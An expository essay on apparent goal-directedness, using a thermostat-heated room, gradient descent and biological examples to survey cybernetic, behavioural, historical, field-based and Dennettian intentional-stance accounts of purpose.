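# Apparent goal-directedness and optimization in systems that minimise error

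## How a system reduces error, and why it can look purposeful

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. People say it is trying to hold the room at 20 degrees, and this description works well enough to predict what will happen after someone opens a window. People also speak this way about bacteria that swim towards oxygen and neural networks trained on data. Goal-directedness is the property of acting towards an outcome, and biologists, engineers and philosophers have argued for some eighty years about what a system must have to count as goal-directed. Goal-directedness is apparent when assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, although nothing in the system is known to represent or weigh that goal. Whether apparent goal-directedness differs from real goal-directedness is also disputed.

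The heated room makes a good test case because a few symbols describe it completely.

### A room with a heater

Let T be the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outdoors and u the output of the heater. Heat leaks through the walls in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, and the heater adds some back:

dT/dt = −a(T − T_out) + bu

The left side is the rate at which the room warms, in degrees per hour. The number a measures how leaky the walls are, and b converts heater output into degrees per hour. The thermostat supplies the rule for the heater:

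u = K(r − T)

Here r is the number on the dial and K fixes how much heat each degree of shortfall calls up. Take a = 0.1, bK = 0.9, an outdoor temperature of 5 degrees and a dial at 20. The room stops changing when leak and heating balance, that is, when 0.1(T − 5) = 0.9(20 − T), and this happens at 18.5 degrees. If the temperature outside drops to 0, the same sum gives 18.0. (Above 20 degrees the rule makes u negative, so strictly the device also cools. An ordinary heater would just switch off and leave the cooling to the walls, and the room would come to rest at the same place.)

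The number r is the set point, the reference value towards which a feedback loop moves a variable. The error is the difference between a variable's value and a reference value, here r − T, which is 1.5 degrees on the milder night and 2 on the colder one. An error in this sense does not imply a mistake, and it exists whether or not anything in the room represents it. In negative feedback, a deviation causes a change that reduces the deviation. Here, a colder room gets more heat, which makes it less cold. If the heater were wired in reverse, the deviation would grow.

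The room never settles at its set point, because the heater gives heat only in proportion to the error and so gives none when the error is zero. A room that starts the evening at exactly 20 degrees begins to cool at 1.5 degrees an hour, and its error grows from zero to 1.5 degrees. Feedback reduces the error relative to what it would have been without feedback. Left unheated, the room would sink to the outdoor temperature, 15 degrees below the set point, and the loop divides that 15 by 1 + bK/a, which is 10. Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, derives the same kind of division for an electrically heated plate. When the surroundings cool by 5 degrees Fahrenheit, a plate on fixed power ends up 5 degrees too cold, while one with a sensor and a feedback gain of 10 ends up 0.45 degrees too cold. A larger gain shrinks the remaining error without removing it, though a controller that also adds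 up past error can remove it.

The room returns to 18.5 degrees after a disturbance. With these numbers, any deviation shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size every hour, so a room that starts at 5 degrees reaches 13.5 after one hour and 17.8 after three. The set of starting states from which a system moves to the same end state, or small set of end states, is its basin of attraction. In the equation, every starting temperature lies in the basin. The basin would have a lower limit for a real boiler whose pipes freeze, because below some temperature the heat would never come on and the room's temperature would follow the weather.

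### Slopes, policies and utilities

Gradient descent reduces error by calculation. A programmer writes the error as a function of some adjustable number, and the computer works out the slope of that function at the present value, moves the number a small step downhill and repeats. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what the word "optimization" should cover, uses the square root of two as an example. The error is (x² − 2)², the first guess is 1, and each step is a thousandth of the slope, so the guess rises to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and eventually to 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the later steps bring it back. Only some first guesses lead to the square root of two, although the essay allows any number. A start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a start at 0 stays there because the slope is zero, and from 30 the steps overshoot by more each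 time and never settle. The training of neural networks commonly relies on the same procedure, applied to millions or billions of adjustable numbers at once, with the error measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

The room's temperature also moves down a slope. With the numbers above, its equation reduces to dT/dt = −(T − 18.5), which is steepest descent on the bowl-shaped curve ½(T − 18.5)², although nobody computes the slope. The bottom of the bowl is at 18.5, not the temperature set on the dial, and it moves to 18.0 when the night turns cold.

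In the study of decisions, a policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of inputs. The thermostat's policy is u = K(r − T), which uses only the latest reading. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises Russell and Norvig's classification, which calls a system that acts on its present input by fixed rules a simple reflex agent. A policy also covers inputs the system has never met. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume an observer who knows how the system would behave under any sequence of inputs. A record of past behaviour may not be enough to identify the policy. Suppose the room's heater has jammed and delivers a constant 1.35 degrees per hour. On a night of 5 degrees the room rests at 18.5, exactly as it does with a working thermostat, so a month of such nights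 would not reveal the fault. On a night of 0 degrees, which would reveal it, the room falls to 13.5.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. An obvious choice for the room is −(T − 20)², which is zero at 20 degrees and −2.25 at 18.5. The thermostat does not maximise this function, because a device that did, with a strong enough heater, would hold the room at 20. But suppose we subtract a penalty for heating, (100/9)h², where h is the heating in degrees per hour. The best resting temperature is then 18.5 when it is 5 degrees outside and 18.0 when it is 0, and it matches the thermostat's at every other outside temperature too. An onlooker could fairly conclude that someone is controlling the heater and weighing comfort against the gas bill. Yet the device has only a gain and a dial, and the figure 100/9 appears nowhere in it. Other functions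 also fit its behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with anything a system does.

### What the onlooker is tempted to say

An onlooker can read a thermometer in the room, another in the garden, and the gas meter. One evening the temperature outside drops from 5 degrees to 0. Over the next few hours the room cools by half a degree and gas use rises by a third. The onlooker would naturally say that the heating wants the room at 20 degrees, has noticed the cold and is trying harder.

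The heater's rule does not include the outdoor temperature. When the cold arrives, the heater still delivers 1.35 degrees per hour while the walls now lose 1.85. Its output rises only as the room cools, until heating and heat loss balance at 1.8. The heater seems to try harder because the number fed into its rule is larger, but K stays the same all night. The only part of the equation that corresponds to wanting is r, a constant, and the temperature never settles at that value.

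The onlooker's report is still useful, because it correctly describes the direction of every change without anyone having to measure the walls. Whether it is right about anything else is an open question. One psychological explanation for why such reports come so easily is that people have a built-in bias, present from a young age, towards seeing intention and purpose where there is none. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, cites many studies suggesting that this bias exists, and adds that scientists and philosophers may share it.

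A second room puts more strain on the report. This one has no heater and no thermostat. One of its walls is thin and backs onto a large flat that somebody else keeps at 20 degrees, and heat crosses that wall nine times as readily as it crosses the outer one. Its temperature obeys

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 0.9(20 − T)

which is the first room's equation to the letter. The second room rests at 18.5 degrees, recovers from an open window at the same speed and draws a third more heat when the night turns cold. Few people would say that it wants to be at 20 degrees, or that it tries.

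### Four questions inside one word

Part of the trouble lies in the word "goal", which runs together at least four questions about a system.

The room's goal may simply mean the temperature at which it ends up. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, similarly treats a goal as an attractor, a state or set of states to which a system tends to return after a disturbance. The system must have a flow of energy that keeps it away from equilibrium, but it needs neither conscious intention nor causes that run backwards in time. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* starts from the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Read strictly, the maxim gives the heated room a goal of 18.5 degrees in the early evening and 18.0 by midnight, but never the 20 that its owner would name.

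One way for a system to produce goal-directed behaviour, Okasha writes, is to have an inner state that represents the goal, compare it with the actual state and change the actual state to match. A thermostat seems to fit this description, but whether it does may depend on how it is built. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* points out that the set point may be a number programmed into a digital controller or only a parameter in the design of an analogue one. Both kinds can produce the same temperature curve in the room. A system's internal process can also be directed at a goal the system cannot reach. Okasha gives the example of a salmon heading for its natal stream after the stream has dried up.

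The purpose a system serves can differ from the variable it holds steady. A heater's control loop runs the same way whether its owner bought it for comfort or to keep damp off a piano. A designer or outside observer specifies the goal of such a machine in advance, whereas *A Matter of Time* (2026) adopts the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson's view that a living organisation generates its own most basic goal, which is to stay viable. Evolved behaviour can also serve a purpose other than keeping its variable steady. Okasha discusses an old example from the philosopher Larry Wright, freshwater plankton that move up and down through the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright called the goal of the movement. He took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the real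 advantage is more likely something such as avoiding predators. On either account, the movement evolved because of a benefit other than constant light.

Finally, the question may be which description predicts the system best. Daniel Dennett, who used the thermostat as a puzzle case, held that all that matters is whether it is useful to treat a system as having beliefs and desires. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools, such as control theory, predict and control the system well, and so they count a home thermostat as an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also tie goals to how well a description fits, but they are more sceptical. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness cannot be objective because it captures only how well a formal model fits the system. Abel and colleagues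 develop this worry with a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees. "Set the temperature to 20" describes its behaviour perfectly, and they ask what would make that a meaningful goal rather than an empty one.

McGregor and colleagues think the same behaviour can be explained both by mechanism and by goals and beliefs, and that the two kinds of explanation need not compete. Their view does not settle whether the fourth question can stand in for the other three. Levin and Resnik come close to saying it can, since they think good traction is enough for a goal to exist. Okasha thinks goal-directedness is defensible as an objective feature of the world only if the systems in question share something in their inner workings, which a good fit with behaviour cannot establish.

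## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists and philosophers hoped to define purpose by outward behaviour alone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) started the modern argument with their essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They proposed to study an object through its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it, and they deliberately ignored its internal structure. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

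### Steering by error

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its own behaviour is not purposeful because its movement has no final condition to reach. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right.

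Negative feedback steers some purposeful behaviour while it is under way. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the old word "teleological" for this kind. They counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but without feedback, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from the snake's eye to its muscles and correct the movement. Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it reacts to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what they called second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

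Under this scheme, the behaviour of the heated room from the previous section is teleological and non-predictive, because its heater supplies the energy and the error controls the heater. The room warmed through a neighbour's wall is passive, because its heat comes from next door. The two rooms obey the same equation, but the scheme classifies them differently because their energy comes from different sources.

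Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague. They kept it because a person acting voluntarily selects a purpose, such as lifting a glass of water, and the muscles follow without separate commands. They called this a physiological fact. They therefore supported a definition meant to apply to behaviour observed from outside by appealing to a process inside people.

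Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, replied that the definitions were too broad. He pointed out that a static object counts as behaving if other things move around it. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", which ordinarily covers any mutual relationship. On that reading, a runaway lorry that ends up in a ditch meets the definition, because it has supplied its own energy and reached a definite spatial relation to another object. Only the words "may be interpreted" could exclude the lorry, and the definition gives no rule for interpreting. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything they had written.

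### Persistence, plasticity and independence

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff also wanted one account that would cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines, but he set stricter conditions. His central idea was that a single cause produces both a change in circumstances and a response that fits the change, and that a different cause, within limits, would have produced a different pair that fitted equally well. A single match between response and circumstance was not enough, because it could be luck. In the example of the heated room, a cold front increases the heat lost through the walls and, by cooling the room, also increases the heat supplied by the heater. A milder front would have increased both by less.

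The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's account of goal-directedness emphasised plasticity, the capacity to reach the same end in varied circumstances and through different chains of causes. His 1947 version is still in use, and Kodaj builds a new definition of goal-directedness on it in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave the approach its best-known form. He called a system's behaviour plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting points, and persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His favourite biological example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that the kidneys take water out of the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both change their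 rate when the animal drinks or sweats.

Persistence and the ability to reach the same end from many starting points are closely related. The room's equation depends only on its present temperature, so an open window that cools it to 14 degrees just gives it a new starting point. A system like this is therefore persistent whenever it can reach its end from many starting points, and any stable resting state with a reasonably wide basin of attraction gives it both properties. Reaching an end by alternative means requires more than a stable resting state. The room has only its heater, whereas a mammal short of water can produce less urine or draw water from its muscles.

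Following Sommerhoff, Nagel added a requirement meant to exclude systems that merely settle. The variables that control the behaviour must be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A marble in a bowl seems to fail this requirement because its position fixes the force on it. At a small distance x from the centre of a round bowl of radius R, a marble of mass m feels a force of about mgx/R towards the centre, where g is the strength of gravity. In the heated room, the error fixes the heater's output only because somebody connected the two. If the wire is cut, a room at 10 degrees is compatible with any heater setting. Nagel made the same point about the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. Once an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread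 at any engine speed.

### The marble in the bowl

Without the independence requirement, the marble would count as goal-directed, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl and returns there after a push. A ball in a valley poses a similar problem for definitions of optimization. The account therefore depends on which variables have to be independent, and Bedau considers six answers.

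If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables of some kind, an idealised marble is excluded, but a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature still qualifies. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but admits a steel bob swinging above a magnet, which is subject to both gravity and magnetism. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the mammal's blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes most of the systems that Nagel wanted to count as goal-directed, because a system that works properly matches its response to the disturbance.

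Nagel's later version sets aside any balance that the system itself brings about. The governor then qualifies, because its arms and the engine's speed are unrelated until someone connects them. Bedau replies that the marble qualifies too. If the bowl shatters, moving the marble no longer produces a force that returns it, so the balance depended on the structure of the bowl as well as on the law of gravity. The balance in each of the two rooms also depends on structure, because the heating stops responding to the room's temperature if the thermostat's wire is cut in one room or the thin wall is insulated in the other.

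The last condition for goal-directedness that Bedau considers is that the link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum hanging from a balloon by a rubber band, with further attachments, in which the band's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The link is complex and indirect, but nobody would say the pendulum has a goal.

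His argument against the governor is the most damaging of these because it challenges the distinction between law and structure on which Nagel relied. A wire still differs from a wall, since the wire carries a weak signal that controls a separate supply of energy, while the wall carries the heat itself. But anyone who appeals to this difference is appealing to mechanism and no longer defining goals by the pattern of movement.

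One could instead accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel resisted this because the term would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that we would attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems. Suppose the thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too high. On a 5-degree night, the room will settle at 16.7 degrees and return there after every disturbance as reliably as it would return to 18.5 with an accurate sensor, so we could not detect the fault by checking for persistence and plasticity.

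### A mouse that is not there

A cat can crouch at a mousehole with no mouse inside. In 1959, Israel Scheffler used such cases to argue against accounts that define a goal by a relation to some actual object. An absent mouse cannot provide the final correlation with another object or event that the 1943 definition requires, or the signals from the goal that feedback requires.

Persistence does not identify the missing mouse either. If a noise distracts the cat and it comes back, it comes back to the hole. Plasticity does better if it covers what the cat would do, since the cat would catch a mouse in many circumstances that include one. But it would probably also pounce on a vole or a clockwork toy, so what it would catch does not determine which of these it is waiting for. And some searches could not succeed in any circumstances. For centuries people tried to square the circle with ruler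 and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann's work of 1882 showed to be impossible. Independence does not help, because it concerns how the parts of a system are connected, regardless of what the system is looking for.

### Several ends at once

When the heated room settles at 18.5 degrees, everything that depends smoothly on its temperature settles too. A thermometer on the wall settles at 65.3 degrees Fahrenheit, a metal curtain rail at a certain length, and the heater at a certain output. Each returns to its value after the window closes, and from the same range of starting temperatures. We therefore cannot use persistence or plasticity to identify warmth, rather than the length of the curtain rail, as the goal. Independence doesn't help either, because cutting the thermostat's wire disturbs all of them at once.

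Some systems can reach only one of several possible end states. The gradient-descent calculation in the previous section reaches either the positive or the negative square root of two, depending on the first guess. Every step is consistent with two descriptions of its goal, which could be the root on the same side of zero as the first guess or any number whose square is two.

Okasha prefers to look at inner workings because of problems like these. He takes them to show that a process's behaviour is compatible with many different goals, even if considering how it would behave in other circumstances may rule some out. Two other responses are to consider the system's past or its surroundings.

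### Looking to the past

Larry Wright proposed that a behaviour B has the goal G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. Natural selection, learning or design can satisfy the second condition. A woodpecker hunts for grubs because hunting this way fed its ancestors, and a thermostat switches on the heat because engineers kept a design that warmed rooms.

This handles the hard cases. The marble rolls down because of the slope beneath it at each moment, not because rolling tends to take it to the bottom. Cats crouch at holes because crouching has often led to catching mice, so crouching at an empty hole is still goal-directed. The thermostat's behaviour is not directed at the curtain rail's length, because nobody installed the thermostat to control that length.

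However, the problem of several ends returns when a behaviour has a result that leads to a further benefit, a case Okasha considers. A bacterium swims, reaches oxygen and then grows faster. If faster growth gave its ancestors an advantage, so did reaching oxygen, and selection favoured swimming because of both. Choosing one of these results as the goal is partly a matter of convention. The plankton from the previous section are also a problem for Wright's formula. If they evolved their daily movement because it protects them from predators, the formula seems to make safety the goal instead of constant light.

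Wright's formula may also count too many things as goal-directed. In 1976 Christopher Boorse, criticising Wright's parallel account of biological function, described a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The gas keeps escaping because it knocks out the person who would have stopped it, so the leak has a goal if the formula is taken literally.

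Another objection is that a system's goals don't seem to depend on its history. An exact copy of a woodpecker, assembled by accident, would hunt for grubs just as skilfully, but on a historical account its hunting would have no goal because the copy has no past. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, avoid this consequence by deriving biological standards from how a living system maintains itself now. On their view, a heart ought to pump because the liver, lungs and veins currently depend on its pumping.

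The biologist Ernst Mayr attributed goal-directedness to an evolved program, written mainly in DNA, that encodes the end of a process before the process begins. He held that negative feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel answered that the knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal. Okasha questions the idea of a genetic program itself, because genes respond constantly to their surroundings and do not work like a fixed set of instructions.

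### Looking to the surroundings

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of a goal-directed system and explain both by a field, a large physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. For example, the sound of a ship's engines fills the water around a homing torpedo. The sound can direct the torpedo from wherever it starts, which accounts for plasticity, and from wherever a current pushes it, which accounts for persistence. Similarly, a dung beetle rolls its ball in a straight line at night by using the Milky Way as a reference. A watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself, whereas a mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until its owner resets it.

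On this view the marble is no longer a counterexample, because McShea and Babcock count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, under the guidance of gravity, but only to a low degree. The degree depends on how many levels of guidance are nested inside one another and how many such hierarchies operate in parallel. The ball has one level, a bacterium has a few, and a beetle has many, including separate systems for steering, feeding and growth. A hurricane also counts, since it rebuilds itself over warm water after disturbances. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers Nagel's worry about a term that applies to everything, because systems that all qualify can still be distinguished by how goal-directed they are.

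An absent target need not be a problem. The torpedo follows sound, so it would also chase a loudspeaker. The cat at the empty hole is a harder case, because a missing mouse produces no field. McShea and Babcock can appeal to fields in the cat's brain, as they do for human wants, because they insist that "external" means external to the thing being guided, which may itself be part of an animal. But this moves much of the explanation back inside the animal. For a related reason, Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness and measure agency by the number and depth of the fields within the agent.

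What counts as a field is also unclear. The John Templeton Foundation's project description *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory* lists this among the questions that need more work, along with how fields direct the things inside them. A field also does not determine which way a system inside it will go. The same light attracts one insect and drives another under a stone. Warm air surrounds the thermostat's sensor, but nothing in the air corresponds to the 20 on the dial. McShea and Babcock are right that a sunflower's internal machinery could not find the sun without sunlight, but whether the flower turns towards the light depends on that machinery.

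### Three ways biologists talk about goals

Part of the disagreement may come from applying one definition in several contexts. Okasha distinguishes three, including the debate that Nagel and Mayr took part in and the study of animal behaviour. In the older debate, goals belonged to processes of many kinds, from the growth of an embryo to the migration of birds. Researchers who study animal behaviour use a narrower sense, in which an animal acts towards a goal only if it has a mental representation of it. They test for this by, for example, making a reward unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it. An insect that flies towards a light has a goal in the older sense, but these researchers would use it as an example of behaviour that is not goal-directed.

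Evolutionary biologists also speak as if organisms were rational agents pursuing survival and reproduction. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will die and does not want to waste resources. This is a claim about why the behaviour evolved, and it does not require the rat to reason this way. Okasha thinks this way of speaking captures something real, provided that the organism's traits mostly serve a single overall end. That condition sometimes fails, as when an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The climbing helps the parasite complete its life cycle, so a biologist who asks what the ant gains from it will look for the wrong explanation.

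Wright's formula suits evolutionary explanation best, and the field account was developed to cover the wide range of processes discussed in the older debate. Neither can show that an animal represents its goal, because that requires finding out what happens inside the animal.

### Success and failure

A sensor that reads two degrees too high seems faulty, but neither persistence nor plasticity includes the idea of a fault. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that a standard of success and failure is integral to goal-directedness. They adopt Nagel's formula, in which the parts of a system contribute to its goal, and add that the system must act and that its actions can be more or less reliable, accurate, timely and effective.

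Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Its goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss, and it can go wrong by starting too late, failing to start or blocking a healthy vessel. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a wound exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. A diseased patch on an artery wall can expose the same sequence, and the blood then clots although there is no wound. This is a molecular version of Scheffler's empty mousehole, and it happens because platelets respond to a sign of injury and not to the injury itself.

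Markers also explain why the variable that controls an action can differ from the action's goal. Feeding supplies the tissues with nutrients, but these take hours to arrive, so an animal that ate until they arrived would eat far too much. Instead, it stops partly because its stomach is stretched. Someone who recorded only the stretching would see that it was well regulated but could miss the purpose of the regulation.

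The standard still needs a source. Hill and colleagues base it on survival, Barandiaran and Rama on self-maintenance, and Bedau on benefit. Bedau imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its movement is now good for the creature and forms part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, no condition on the movement alone could have solved Nagel's problem. His account requires a theory of which things have interests, and he does not supply one, although he is confident that plants have them and that the vortex in a draining bath does not. Benefit also seems too strict a test for individual actions, because a smoker hunting for matches is as goal-directed as a woodpecker hunting for grubs, even though smoking harms the smoker.

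The thermostat has no interests, so the standard for judging its success has to come from whoever uses it. When the faulty sensor leaves the room at 16.7 degrees, an owner who wants it close to 20 will call that a failure, but a new tenant who likes a cool room would call the same result a success.

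## The intentional stance

The accounts in the previous section looked for goals in a system's movements, history or surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from prediction instead. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined someone playing against a chess computer and asked how that person could predict the computer's next move.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The player could take the physical stance, which means predicting a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The player would trace the electrical effects of each keystroke through the machine until it printed a move. This would work in principle, but the machine has too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take this stance towards things that have broken, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't start.

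In the design stance, one assumes that each part will do its job and ignores the physical details. A player who had the program could follow its instructions and arrive at the same move. Similarly, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip, but the prediction fails if something such as extreme cold stops the parts from working.

The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer assumes that it has information about the board and aims at checkmate, works out the best move available to it, and expects that move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An intentional prediction is riskier than a design-stance prediction because it can fail even when every part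 works, if the program plays badly, as well as when a part breaks.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a recipe for using the stance. One first decides to treat the system as rational. One then credits it with the beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Next, one adds the desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival and food. Finally, one predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. One can also credit the system with false beliefs, but each needs a special explanation, such as a hallucination or a lie.

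In his 1971 essay, Dennett gave an example of what the recipe can add. Suppose a mouse has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. A law connecting the stimulus to the mouse's bodily movements would predict that it takes four steps and misses the bar. If we assume that the mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it, we expect a fifth step. Dennett argued that behaviourists seemed able to predict behaviour without beliefs and desires only because the experimental box left the animal one way to act on them.

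Dennett did not think that predicting behaviour from the intentional stance explained intelligence. A theory that describes part of a brain as reading a signal assumes some of the intelligence it is meant to explain. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, which must be repaid by finding a mechanism that does the reading.

### The argument

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he added that this did not mean it really had them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. His case can be set out in four premises:

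1. Treating certain systems as rational agents with beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour reliably and across many situations.
2. No cheaper description of these systems predicts their behaviour as well.
3. How well a description predicts a system is an objective fact, whoever is looking.
4. Having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way, and nothing further is needed.

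It follows that these systems have beliefs and desires. Which ones they have depends on the interpretation that predicts best.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for people. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Dennett supported partly by pointing out how hard it is to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it convenient to treat that way. The strategy works a little even for clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning "wants" to find the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. Dennett thought that any attempt to draw the line would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary ruling.

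### The lectern and the thermostat

The second premise is included because of an example Dennett gave in a lecture. He suggested that the lectern in front of him might believe it was at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern did. But Dennett had chosen the belief and desire to fit, and the audience already knew the lectern would not move, so the stance gave them no extra predictive power.

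The intentional stance is slightly more useful for a thermostat. If someone holds a lit match near the sensor, the heating goes off although the room is getting colder. An onlooker who knows nothing about the wiring can predict this by supposing that the thermostat now believes the room is warm. The second room from the first section, which draws its heat through a neighbour's wall, has no sensor that a match could mislead. The same equation describes both rooms in ordinary conditions, but supposing a false belief helps to predict only the room with the thermostat.

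An engineer, however, can use the rule u = K(r − T), where T is the temperature at the sensor, to predict both the effect of the match and how much heat the room will get on any other evening. If we apply the second premise strictly, the thermostat fails, because a description with two constants predicts its behaviour better than one with beliefs and desires. Dennett accepted that engineers don't need the stance here and called the thermostat a degenerate case. He still counted it as a believer, because he saw no point between thermostats and people at which real belief begins.

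Dennett first attributes about half a dozen possible beliefs to a thermostat, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even this attributes too much to it, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. It can believe only that something is too much one way or the other. Its state is about a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler.

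Dennett then imagined adding to the device. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, fewer other jobs remain that the same machinery could do, until we can't imagine it working anywhere except in charge of a heated building. At that point, he held, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Its inner states count as representations because of their part in regulating this behaviour. (Whether every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

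### Martians who need only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that better physicists than us might not need the intentional stance. Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles would regard us as engineers regard thermostats. If they could rightly deny that we have beliefs, our having beliefs would depend on the observer's limited abilities.

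Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. Someone who knows only the actual movements does not know which changes to them would have changed the market's response.

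He illustrated this with a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and cannot understand how the human did it with so little information. A member of Dennett's audience pointed out that the Martian could also have calculated what the human would say. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with no information about the traffic had predicted correctly.

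The reply supports the third premise well, because the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour would exist even if nobody needed it. It gives less support to the fourth, because showing that a pattern is real does not settle whether it is a pattern of beliefs and desires. A gas boiler and an electric heater that follow the same control rule can also keep a room at the same temperature by different physical means. A Martian who followed only the molecules would miss that pattern too, yet control theory describes it without mentioning belief.

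### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a general test for patterns. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. He illustrated this with frames of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so that each frame showed five black bars, and he then added different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits, so a pattern in the frame is real if some description of the frame takes fewer.

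Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs the rule for the bars plus about 90 bits for the exceptions. This is far less than the 900 bits needed to send every dot. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, which is more than sending the whole frame. A more efficient code for the errors needs only about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong at random, no code saves anything on average and the pattern is gone.

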